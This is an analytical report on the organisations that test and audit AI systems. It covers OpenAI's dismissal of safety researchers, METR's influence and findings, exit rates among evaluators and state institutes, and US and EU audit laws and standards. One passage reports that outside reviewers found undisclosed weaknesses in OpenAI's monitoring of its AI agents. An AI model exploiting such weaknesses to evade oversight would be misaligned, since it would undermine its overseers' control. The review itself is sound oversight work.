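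OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

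The published evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Both accounts could also be partly true if the company's confidentiality rules were unclear about how much an employee could tell an evaluator.

The dismissals could make access less useful, because evaluators learn less from employees who fear for their jobs, and Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees also worried that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI still signed METR in November as one of four evaluators, but acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

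### Whose findings developers report

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. Counting how often each organisation appears in these cards is one way to measure influence. The table combines mentions in the cards with evaluators' records of the tests they ran.

| Model | Outside organisations involved |
|---|---|
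| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | METR, Epoch AI, SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | British institute, METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | British institute |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR |

The o3 row comes from OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The names for Mythos Preview come from *METR* and *SecureBio*, two entries in an online index to the model's card. METR lists its own evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. METR appears in four of the five rows, the British institute in three and the American institute in one. These counts are minimums because the table is incomplete.

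A mention in a card can mean very little, because the developer writes the card and chooses what to include. The details of the mention matter more. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, but none found by the American centre. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* had credited both with findings that led the company to strengthen its safeguards.

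Evaluators can also have influence without appearing in a system card. METR's best-known work is a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The Indian Express describes investors and AI researchers studying the chart closely for signs of a slowdown.

The METR graph's popularity does not show that it is accurate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that the tasks differ from real work. For example, a computer can score all of them, which leaves out work that needs human judgement.

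### Findings that changed something

The clearest recent case of a finding that changed a safeguard comes from a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system for three weeks, starting on 21 July 2026. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and the computers they used never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

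OpenAI received a 61-page report and later told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they have not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary in October, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's agreement in November was better on disclosure.

Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring if AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that threshold. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

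Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic then disclosed in a share-sale filing that it had crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had already promised new safety and security measures in response to METR's report. But he also said the company was preparing its own analysis, and the filing relied partly on what Anthropic expected from its next models. METR may therefore have hastened the announcement without causing it.

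The report also changed some experts' minds, even though they could not check most of its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate. McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores alone could be consistent with a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

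Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a much smaller speed-up, said he had been seriously wrong. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. But readers had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they could not see. A new evaluator that made the same redactions would probably have convinced fewer people.

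### Whether access leads to more access

Access to models is one way an evaluator's early lead could grow. An evaluator with good access can find things that others cannot, which improves its reputation and makes it an obvious choice for the next developer that wants a credible reviewer. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar advantage among scientists, in which famous researchers get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work.

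Suppose two equally good evaluators start with one point each and gain a point for every assignment they win. Each evaluator's chance of winning the next assignment is its share of all the points, so whoever wins the first has a two-in-three chance of winning the second. After many assignments, there is a 50 per cent chance that one evaluator will have done at least three quarters of the work, although neither is better. This rule is hypothetical, and it would not hold if a developer chose the other evaluator to get a second opinion.

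METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in October 2025, then a full risk report and some of the company's monitoring in March 2026. By October it had six people inside the company, and its president, Chris Painter, had given written testimony to the United States Senate about the Hugging Face attack.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic still gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This counts against the prediction that developers avoid harsh evaluators, but it is only one case, and METR takes no payment from Anthropic.

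Other evidence suggests that newcomers can still gain access and that older evaluators can lose it. AVERI launched in January 2026 and by August was working unpaid with Google DeepMind. Transluce was not on OpenAI's 2025 list of testers but won a place in November 2026. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, was on the 2025 list but did not win one. Redwood, which had also had access before, was absent too.

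An evaluator can also lose its reputation for being trustworthy quickly. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. If attackers stole a developer's secrets through an evaluator, other developers might deny that evaluator access, however good its research was.

METR has difficulty hiring and cannot accept every assignment, which leaves room for other organisations. If an early lead is nonetheless a strong advantage, at least three quarters of the embedded agreements that leading developers sign in 2027 and 2028 should go to organisations that already had one by the end of 2026. This prediction is an inference from research on scientists' reputations. If newcomers won half or more of the agreements, an early lead would matter much less than METR's rise suggests.

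## How many have closed, merged or changed their mandate

None of the thirteen evaluators or ten state institutes counted in 2026 appears to have left the field so far, though some should eventually close if they compete for staff, access and money. The organisations that have most clearly ended since 2023 were close to these groups, such as a university research institute and an intergovernmental forum.

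When an organisation closes, its staff disperse and nobody takes over all of its work. In an absorption, a larger organisation takes over a smaller one and keeps its own name and management. In a merger, two organisations combine into a new one. In a spin-out, part of an organisation leaves to become a separate organisation. Closures, absorptions and mergers reduce the number of organisations, spin-outs increase it, and a new name or mandate leaves it unchanged.

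| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | METR | Spin-out from the Alignment Research Center | Its incubation period was over |
| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute | Closure | None from the university; former staff blame bureaucracy |
| July 2024 | Global Partnership on AI | Merger with the OECD's work on AI | Lower costs and less duplication |
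| February 2025 | British institute | New name | A focus on security risks |
| June 2025 | American institute | New name and mandate | A focus on "demonstrable risks" and American competitiveness |
| December 2025 | Network of state institutes | New name and emphasis | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI |
| March 2026 | Faculty | Absorption by Accenture | Accenture wanted its skills and products |
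| March 2026 (announced) | Promptfoo | Absorption by OpenAI | OpenAI wanted its testing tools |
| May 2026 | NIST's AI consortium | New name and wider mandate | More work on innovation and adoption |
| October 2026 | American centre | Second new name | None published; it matches the president's preferred term |

These ten cases are a minimum because the count omits organisations that gradually stopped working without announcing it. The people involved also had reasons to describe events favourably.

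### A closure and two spin-outs

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. Its researchers studied large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI, but did not test models for developers or write technical standards. Some people in today's field did early work there or with its staff. Its list of key papers includes a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, now at AVERI, on the malicious use of AI.

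In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, stopped it from raising money and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, in Daily Nous, describes how lead researchers and most of a promising junior group left because of the freeze, years before the institute closed.

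Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on bureaucracy. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* reports that Bostrom complained of pressure to conform to the habits of a philosophy faculty when most of his researchers were not philosophers. The university's statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, gives no reason, so almost everything known about the cause comes from former staff.

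Resource dependence theory fits this case well. The faculty controlled whether the institute could raise or spend money, even though it did not supply all of it. Staff once had to do a great deal of paperwork to receive a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Crowding fits less well, because the freeze began in 2020, before most of the AI institutes and evaluators existed. It may have contributed later, when newer organisations could hire departing staff and the institute could not replace them.

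The Centre for the Governance of AI outlived the institute. It began there and became independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Four of the Centre's staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage in 2026.

METR's spin-out was friendlier, judging by public accounts. Beth Barnes founded the team alone in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests of AI models. METR announced the split in September 2023 and completed it on 4 December, describing it as the end of an incubation period. TIME reported that it had 20 employees by March 2024. The spin-out fits the claim that existing organisations help new ones to start, but a single success is weak evidence for it.

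### The merger of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with 15 members, led by Canada and France. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted its secretariat under an agreement due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, so the members extended the old one by six months while they looked for a permanent arrangement.

A working group that began with 18 members met five times and proposed two options. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own work on AI. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024. The plan kept the GPAI name and gave all participating countries equal standing, whether or not they belonged to the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The OECD announced the merger in July, with 44 countries taking part (OECD, 2024).

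GPAI's formal merger with the OECD resembled an absorption. The combined body uses an OECD secretariat and follows the OECD's rules, including its budget rules. GPAI's group of experts joined the OECD's. Whether GPAI counts as an exit depends on whether keeping its name and a role in the combined body is enough to count as survival.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the difficulties of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to three weaknesses. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran its working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Other governments found it very hard to send money to those centres, and contributions were small or voluntary, so the budget was unstable and staff kept leaving. GPAI's experts thought their job was to recommend policy, while several governments wanted only practical tools from them.

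Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The American centre gets more than that from Congress, so GPAI failed for some reason other than its members being unable to afford it.

The merger does not fit well with the view that overlapping organisations settle into different tasks. Most of GPAI's members also belonged to the OECD, and Gehring and Faude expect a division of labour when memberships overlap in this way. Some governments tried to create one, with the OECD and similar bodies making policy and GPAI helping to put it into practice. But the OECD then produced practical tools itself, such as a system for classifying AI and a project to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted to see results moved towards it.

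An ecologist would see this as competition, with a stronger organisation taking over a weaker one's niche. A resource dependence theorist would point to GPAI's reliance on the OECD for its secretariat and the little time it had to find another host. Both explanations are plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the published documents which matters more, because they leave out why the hosting talks failed and which countries objected.

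### Purchases of commercial firms

Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 and completed the purchase on 16 March. Faculty mainly builds AI systems for businesses and governments, including one that gave the National Health Service early warnings during the pandemic. AI safety is one of several services it sells. According to Accenture (2026), more than 400 Faculty employees joined Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer.

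Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Accenture's effort to present itself as a leader in AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that competition among evaluators had weakened Faculty. The companies did not disclose the price, which might have shown whether Faculty was struggling.

Faculty's exit did not reduce the amount of outside testing. Six months later, Anthropic chose Faculty's team as embedded evaluators. A count of organisations would show Faculty as a loss, although its people are still testing models, with far more financial backing.

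Promptfoo, a start-up, makes software that businesses use to find weaknesses in their own AI applications by attacking them. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in workplaces. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using Promptfoo's tools. The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions.

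Resource dependence theory would predict this kind of purchase, because OpenAI's business customers need a way to test AI agents and OpenAI would no longer have to rely on an outside supplier for it. The purchase may also make Promptfoo less useful to others. OpenAI said it would continue the free version of the software, but a company owned by OpenAI could not independently evaluate OpenAI's models.

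There is no full count of acquisitions of firms that test AI. SecurityWeek tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 (about 3 per cent) involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. The rise is too small to show that larger companies are buying up testing firms, and it is not known how many of the 13 deals involved such firms.

### New names for state bodies

Government bodies have changed their names and mandates more often than they have closed. The British institute has changed once and the American one twice, each time in line with its government's priorities. The network they belong to later changed its name and mandate too.

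Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. The network grew out of an agreement at the Seoul summit that May. Germany and Italy had joined that agreement, as CFG noted, but neither was among the ten members at the launch. Kenya was one of the ten, and the European Commission represented the EU.

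The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) notes that the network also intended to focus on developing testing and evaluation methods.

The network's emphasis has moved from making AI safe towards measuring it and encouraging people to use it. Its July 2026 guidance, published under its new initials (NAAIMES, 2026), opens with the need for shared methods that build trust and "support confident adoption". But testing was always central to the network, and its ten members are the same, so its work may have changed less than its language.

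The timing fits the sponsor view, because the network dropped "safety" from its name only after Britain and the United States had dropped it from the names of their institutes. The focus on measurement could also be specialisation, which would fit the view that organisations divide up the work. There is no public account of which member proposed the new name or whether any resisted, so the cause remains uncertain.

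In America, NIST also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and on promoting American AI. NIST explicitly linked the change to an executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. One of the consortium's six task groups restarts its earlier work on chemical and biological security.

CFG's brief of September 2024 is a useful check on the sponsor view because it predates all of these changes, and both of its forecasts look right so far. CFG warned that the American institute might become less important under a new president if its funding stayed uncertain, and expected Britain to lead the network.

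### Whether the three populations differ

Judged by purchases alone, consolidation appears mainly among commercial firms. Larger companies bought or agreed to buy Faculty and Promptfoo, while no state institute has taken over another and no larger company is known to have bought a non-profit evaluator. GPAI is the main exception. Changes of mandate are concentrated among state bodies, which account for five of the ten cases in the table. No standards bodies appear in the table, as one would expect of old organisations with many members.

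Ownership could explain much of this without any difference in competition. The shareholders of a start-up can make money by selling it. Nobody can sell a state institute, and a non-profit has no shareholders who would profit from a merger. A government that wants different work from its institute can simply give it new instructions. **Competition could therefore be equally strong in all three populations and still lead to purchases in only one.**

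The commercial evidence is also thin, because neither Faculty nor Promptfoo was among the thirteen evaluators and both sell mainly to businesses that use AI. Among the thirteen, consolidation has so far meant unequal growth, with METR gaining money and access faster than most. Name changes also happen outside government, and Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.

No one has documented an evaluator losing its clients after harsh reports and then closing or selling itself, so these cases do not test the view that lenient evaluators drive out strict ones.

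### Cooperation without merging

Organisations that share a problem can also cooperate without merging. The 2023 proposal *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* argued that evaluators would need to cooperate in this way. It warned of too few kinds of evaluator, badly distributed effort and "races to the bottom", in which standards fall as organisations compete.

The AI Evaluator Forum's eight founders, who include METR, RAND and SecureBio, keep their own staff and funders. The Forum launched publicly in San Diego in December 2025, and Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a network of independent organisations "working in the public interest". The speakers included Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the American centre, and people from five of the founding organisations. The Forum also planned to release its first standard at the launch.

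A shared standard could make it harder for developers to play evaluators off against each other. If METR and Transluce both insist on the same minimum conditions, a developer gains nothing by threatening to replace one with the other. But five of the thirteen evaluators, including Apollo Research and Gray Swan, were not founders of the Forum, and a developer could still turn to them unless they apply similar conditions. A minimum standard also would not stop two members from running the same test.

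Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor lacking some of the necessary skills could subcontract part of the work or form a consortium. For example, a general evaluator could examine a developer's security and hire SecureBio to judge its safeguards against biological weapons. They also recommend an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities. These arrangements would let small specialists take part in large audits without joining a larger organisation, as resource partitioning predicts.

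State institutes cooperate through joint tests and common guidance. The joint tests let countries such as Kenya contribute without paying for a full testing team. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the members continued to work on best practice in Seoul in 2026. Participants there did not agree on how much to share. According to the institute, they noted that evaluators have limited money, staff and time, and that publishing a method could help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

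The organisations that check compliance with standards have their own group, the AIQI Consortium. The TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies, formed it with Britain's national accreditation body. IAF, an international accreditation association, has since joined. The consortium aims to bring together organisations with different roles, so its members have less reason to compete than the evaluators in the Forum do.

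Cooperation can end in absorption, as it did for GPAI and the OECD, but members of the Forum depend on one another much less than GPAI depended on the OECD. The Forum is a year old, so it is too early to tell whether membership helps an evaluator survive.

### How to calculate an exit rate

An exit rate is the number of exits divided by the number of *organisation-years*, which are the years that all the organisations in a group existed, added together. Ten organisations that each exist for three years provide 30 organisation-years. If researchers followed a group for 150 organisation-years and saw three exits, the rate would be:

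3 / 150 = 0.02, or 2 per cent a year

Chance could easily have produced one exit or six instead of three, so the true risk is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the annual risk runs from about 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, the chance of seeing three or more exits would be only about one in 40, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be equally small if it were 5.8 per cent. Most of the organisations would last a century at the lower rate, but half would be gone in about twelve years at the higher one.

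The actual numbers are smaller. The network listed the same ten members in November 2024 and July 2026, which gives about 17 organisation-years if membership is used as a rough substitute for having an institute. It is rough because Australia joined before opening its institute. The thirteen evaluators add about 11 organisation-years between the end of January and the end of November 2026. When there are no exits, the upper end of the interval is about 3.7 divided by the number of organisation-years.

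| Group | Organisation-years | Known exits | Estimated yearly rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the network | 17 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 22% |
| Thirteen evaluators | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 34% |
| Invented example | 150 | 3 | 2% | 0.4 to 5.8% |

A record without exits is compatible with a very high risk of exit. At a yearly risk of 3 per cent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no exits in 17 organisation-years. The thirteen evaluators would not reach 150 organisation-years until mid-2037, even if none exited.

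These intervals also understate the uncertainty because they assume that exits are independent. A crash in AI share prices could close several evaluators in the same year, and a long calm period beforehand would give little warning.

The cases in the first table do not help with the calculation, because Faculty, Promptfoo, GPAI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each a different kind of organisation. Calculating a rate from those four endings would require knowing how many AI consultancies, software start-ups, intergovernmental forums and research institutes were also at risk, and for how long, but no one seems to have counted them.

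### Why lists of living organisations mislead

Counting the years before 2026 would introduce *survivor bias*. The list was made in January 2026, so it could not include an evaluator that opened in 2023 and closed in 2025. The earlier years would add data, since METR, for example, had already survived for more than three, but they would show no exits regardless of how many occurred.

Suppose 20 evaluators opened in January 2023 and two closed at the end of each year. Fourteen would remain in January 2026. That is six closures in 54 organisation-years (20 + 18 + 16), or about 11 per cent a year. A researcher who studied only the 14 survivors would count 42 organisation-years and no closures, and might conclude that evaluators almost never close.

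The thirteen evaluators are this sort of list, since the count included only those active in January 2026. It can be used to follow evaluators forward from that date, but not to work out how many failed before then. The closure of a small group is also easier to miss than that of a famous institute with well-known former staff.

Other mistakes make the risk look too high. A researcher who compared OpenAI's 2025 list of testers with a 2026 list by name alone might count Pattern Labs as closed and Irregular as new, though they are the same company. The same method would count the American institute as having closed twice.

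The remedy is to start with an old list of organisations and find out what happened to each one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 grants from 2025 would be a good start for non-profits. NIST's consortium, with more than 280 organisations, would supply far more organisation-years, but many of its members could stop working on AI testing without closing. A researcher would therefore have to record when each one stopped that work, as well as when it closed, merged or changed its name.

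## Whether laws and standards make room for more organisations or favour a few

A law that requires AI companies to hire an auditor creates work for evaluators. But if it also requires auditors to have a licence, secure offices and liability insurance, it makes that work more expensive to take on. The number of evaluators the law can support depends on both effects.

Suppose eight developers must each have one audit a year, and each audit earns the auditor $1 million after it has paid the staff who did the work. Each auditor has fixed costs, such as security and insurance, which stay the same however many audits it does. Dividing the total earnings of $8 million by one auditor's fixed costs gives the largest number of auditors that could break even.

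| Audits per year | Fixed costs of $1 million per auditor | Fixed costs of $4 million per auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 auditors | 2 auditors |
| 16 | 16 auditors | 4 auditors |

With these invented numbers, a law that doubled the audits but quadrupled the fixed costs would halve the number of auditors, from eight to four. The remaining auditors might then raise their prices, which would make room for a few more. An evaluator with generous donors could also keep operating at a loss.

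### Who has to buy an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of leading AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which began as Senate Bill 315, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days to hire an auditor (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

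The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. This is closer to inspecting a company's procedures than to testing a model. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts of interest. Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

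The Illinois law addresses extreme risks. A version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This focus suits evaluators such as SecureBio better than those that study everyday harms.

Developers must also give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This could help newcomers, because an evaluator with no previous relationship with a developer would have a right to see the developer's documents once hired. But the developer still picks its auditor, and Kalkar and colleagues found nothing in the law that gives a public body the job of approving auditors.

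Five to ten companies are probably large enough to have these duties. Even if there are ten, at least three of the thirteen evaluators counted at the start of 2026 would have no audit to lead.

Two new California laws regulate people who sell audits but do not require anyone to buy one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved both on 9 September 2026. Under the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for approving evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs). A developer can pay its IVO at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

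Developers would gain little from hiring an auditor under the bill. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard would count as relevant evidence but would not settle the case. Under an earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification, and also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

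California's second law creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Much of METR's present work, such as measuring what a model can do, would probably not count as a covered audit, so evaluators could continue it without registering.

Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, started a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organisations. Companies choose whether to use them, and those that pass can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Because the law caps the number of approved organisations in this market, if 20 qualified evaluators applied, at least 15 would be turned away even if there were enough clients for all of them.

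The federal FRONTIER AI Act would create the most demand, since it would require very large developers to have an assessment every six months. Only IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department could carry out these assessments. The bill dates from July 2026, and MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled that September. Like the bill on the American centre, it will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027.

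| Measure | Who must buy | Who may sell | Who approves sellers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | Independent experts | Nobody | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Designated IVOs, alongside other auditors | Government Operations Agency | Law; rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only | The same agency, which runs the register | Law; applies from 2029 |
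| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | Law; pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large developers, twice a year | Licensed IVOs | Commerce Department | Bill; not passed |

**Only the Illinois law has so far created compulsory demand**, and the clients it creates are few and rich.

### What it costs to become a seller

California's register of auditors should be cheap to join. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and an auditor mainly has to describe its services, standards and procedures. Auditors must also keep their records for ten years.

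The staffing rules may be harder to meet. An auditor cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit. Since evaluators recruit from the companies they examine, a small team could be unable to assign its best-qualified member. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit.

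Licensed accounting firms have an advantage. The law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents as long as they follow their own profession's rules. They already have the necessary procedures, whereas a specialist evaluator may have to write its own.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further than California. They want security checks on evaluators' premises, computers and staff, and would make an IVO's approval depend on its staff holding current certificates. Some proficiency tests would be disguised as ordinary work so that evaluators could not prepare for them. A small IVO could meet the quality rules with written protocols and declarations of interests instead of a compliance department. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has the criteria or the institutions to certify AI evaluators.

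A bill in Ohio, HB 628, would let the state withdraw the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) if its methods became obsolete. In AI that could happen within months, so to stay in business an evaluator would have to keep paying for research after it got its licence.

Neither California law requires insurance, but a developer might require outsiders to have it before letting them handle its secrets. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would have made insurance cheaper and entry easier, but it would also have reduced the risk of being sued, which discourages evaluators from writing lenient reports.

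Financial auditing shows that stricter oversight can push small firms out of a market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of American public companies to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and submit to its inspections. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors then left the market. They found that those auditors were of lower quality than the ones that stayed, and that their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. If licensing reduced the number of AI evaluators, safety would therefore not necessarily suffer.

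Licensing can also help a new evaluator. A developer that has never heard of an evaluator may trust a state's approval more than the evaluator's own claims. This would weaken the advantage METR has from being well known, if small evaluators could afford the licence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

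The accord could bring evaluators work more than a year before the Illinois audits begin, and no evaluator needs a federal licence to compete for it. But an evaluator that rents secure offices and hires ten people to serve a client under the accord takes a risk, because the client can drop out. If that happens, a large consulting firm could move the staff to other work, but a small evaluator might have to dismiss them. Voluntary demand therefore probably favours large firms and evaluators with donors. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses self-regulation and could devalue independent verification.

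### How standards bodies pay their way

Auditors also need standards to check companies against, and standards bodies write them. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditing organisations that certify how companies manage AI.

| Body | Main income | Who pays the experts | Usual pace |
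|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through their joint AI committee, SC 42 | Fees from national members and sales of standards | Mostly the experts' employers | About three years |
| CEN and CENELEC, through their joint AI committee, JTC 21 | Fees from national members, and European public grants | Mostly the experts' employers | About three years |
| NIST | Congress | The government pays its own staff | About 9 to 18 months for its main AI guidance |

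ISO and its members, which are national organisations such as the British Standards Institution, earn money by selling standards, and AI is a small part of this business. If nobody bought another AI standard, ISO could still sell standards for food safety or shipping containers, so competition from AI evaluators does not threaten its survival.

The process is slow because many people have to agree. Experts write a draft and comment on it, and the national members then have 12 weeks to vote on a nearly finished version. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

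Large companies can take part in writing standards more easily than small evaluators, because employers pay for the experts' time. Someone who spends a quarter of their working time on a standard for three years costs their employer nine months' salary. Microsoft can afford that far more easily than an evaluator with 20 staff. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that over half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies.

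NIST can publish guidance without a vote of national delegations. It released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about 18 months after it first asked for public comments, and published a supplement on generative AI about nine months after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. But these are voluntary guidelines, which are easier to agree on than a standard with legal weight.

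### The late European standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act by the end of April 2025. That left 23 months for work that usually takes three years, and their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on drafts that had already passed the main vote. They then aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

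Under the AI Act, once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following another organisation's rules gives a company no such protection, so a faster organisation could not simply replace the European standards bodies. Even if the AI Evaluator Forum wrote a better standard in six months, companies might still prefer to wait for the European one.

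The Commission can, however, write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate work. These give companies the same legal protection as a listed European standard. But the Commission has to repeal the overlapping parts of its specifications if a European standard on the same requirements is later listed. CEN and CENELEC could therefore lose control for a few years and then regain it.

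The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay spared companies from having to comply without standards, and spared the standards bodies the main consequence of being late. **Legal recognition protected a slow organisation from faster rivals**, an effect that an ecological model based only on competition would leave out.

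Delays in setting standards can create work for outside assessors. Under the AI Act, providers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can assess themselves if they follow the official standards or specifications in full. If neither exists, they need an outside assessor.

For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice, which was quicker to produce than a European standard. Independent experts wrote it in about nine months, and it came out in July 2025. Until a European standard is published, the Act lets model developers use the code to show that they comply.

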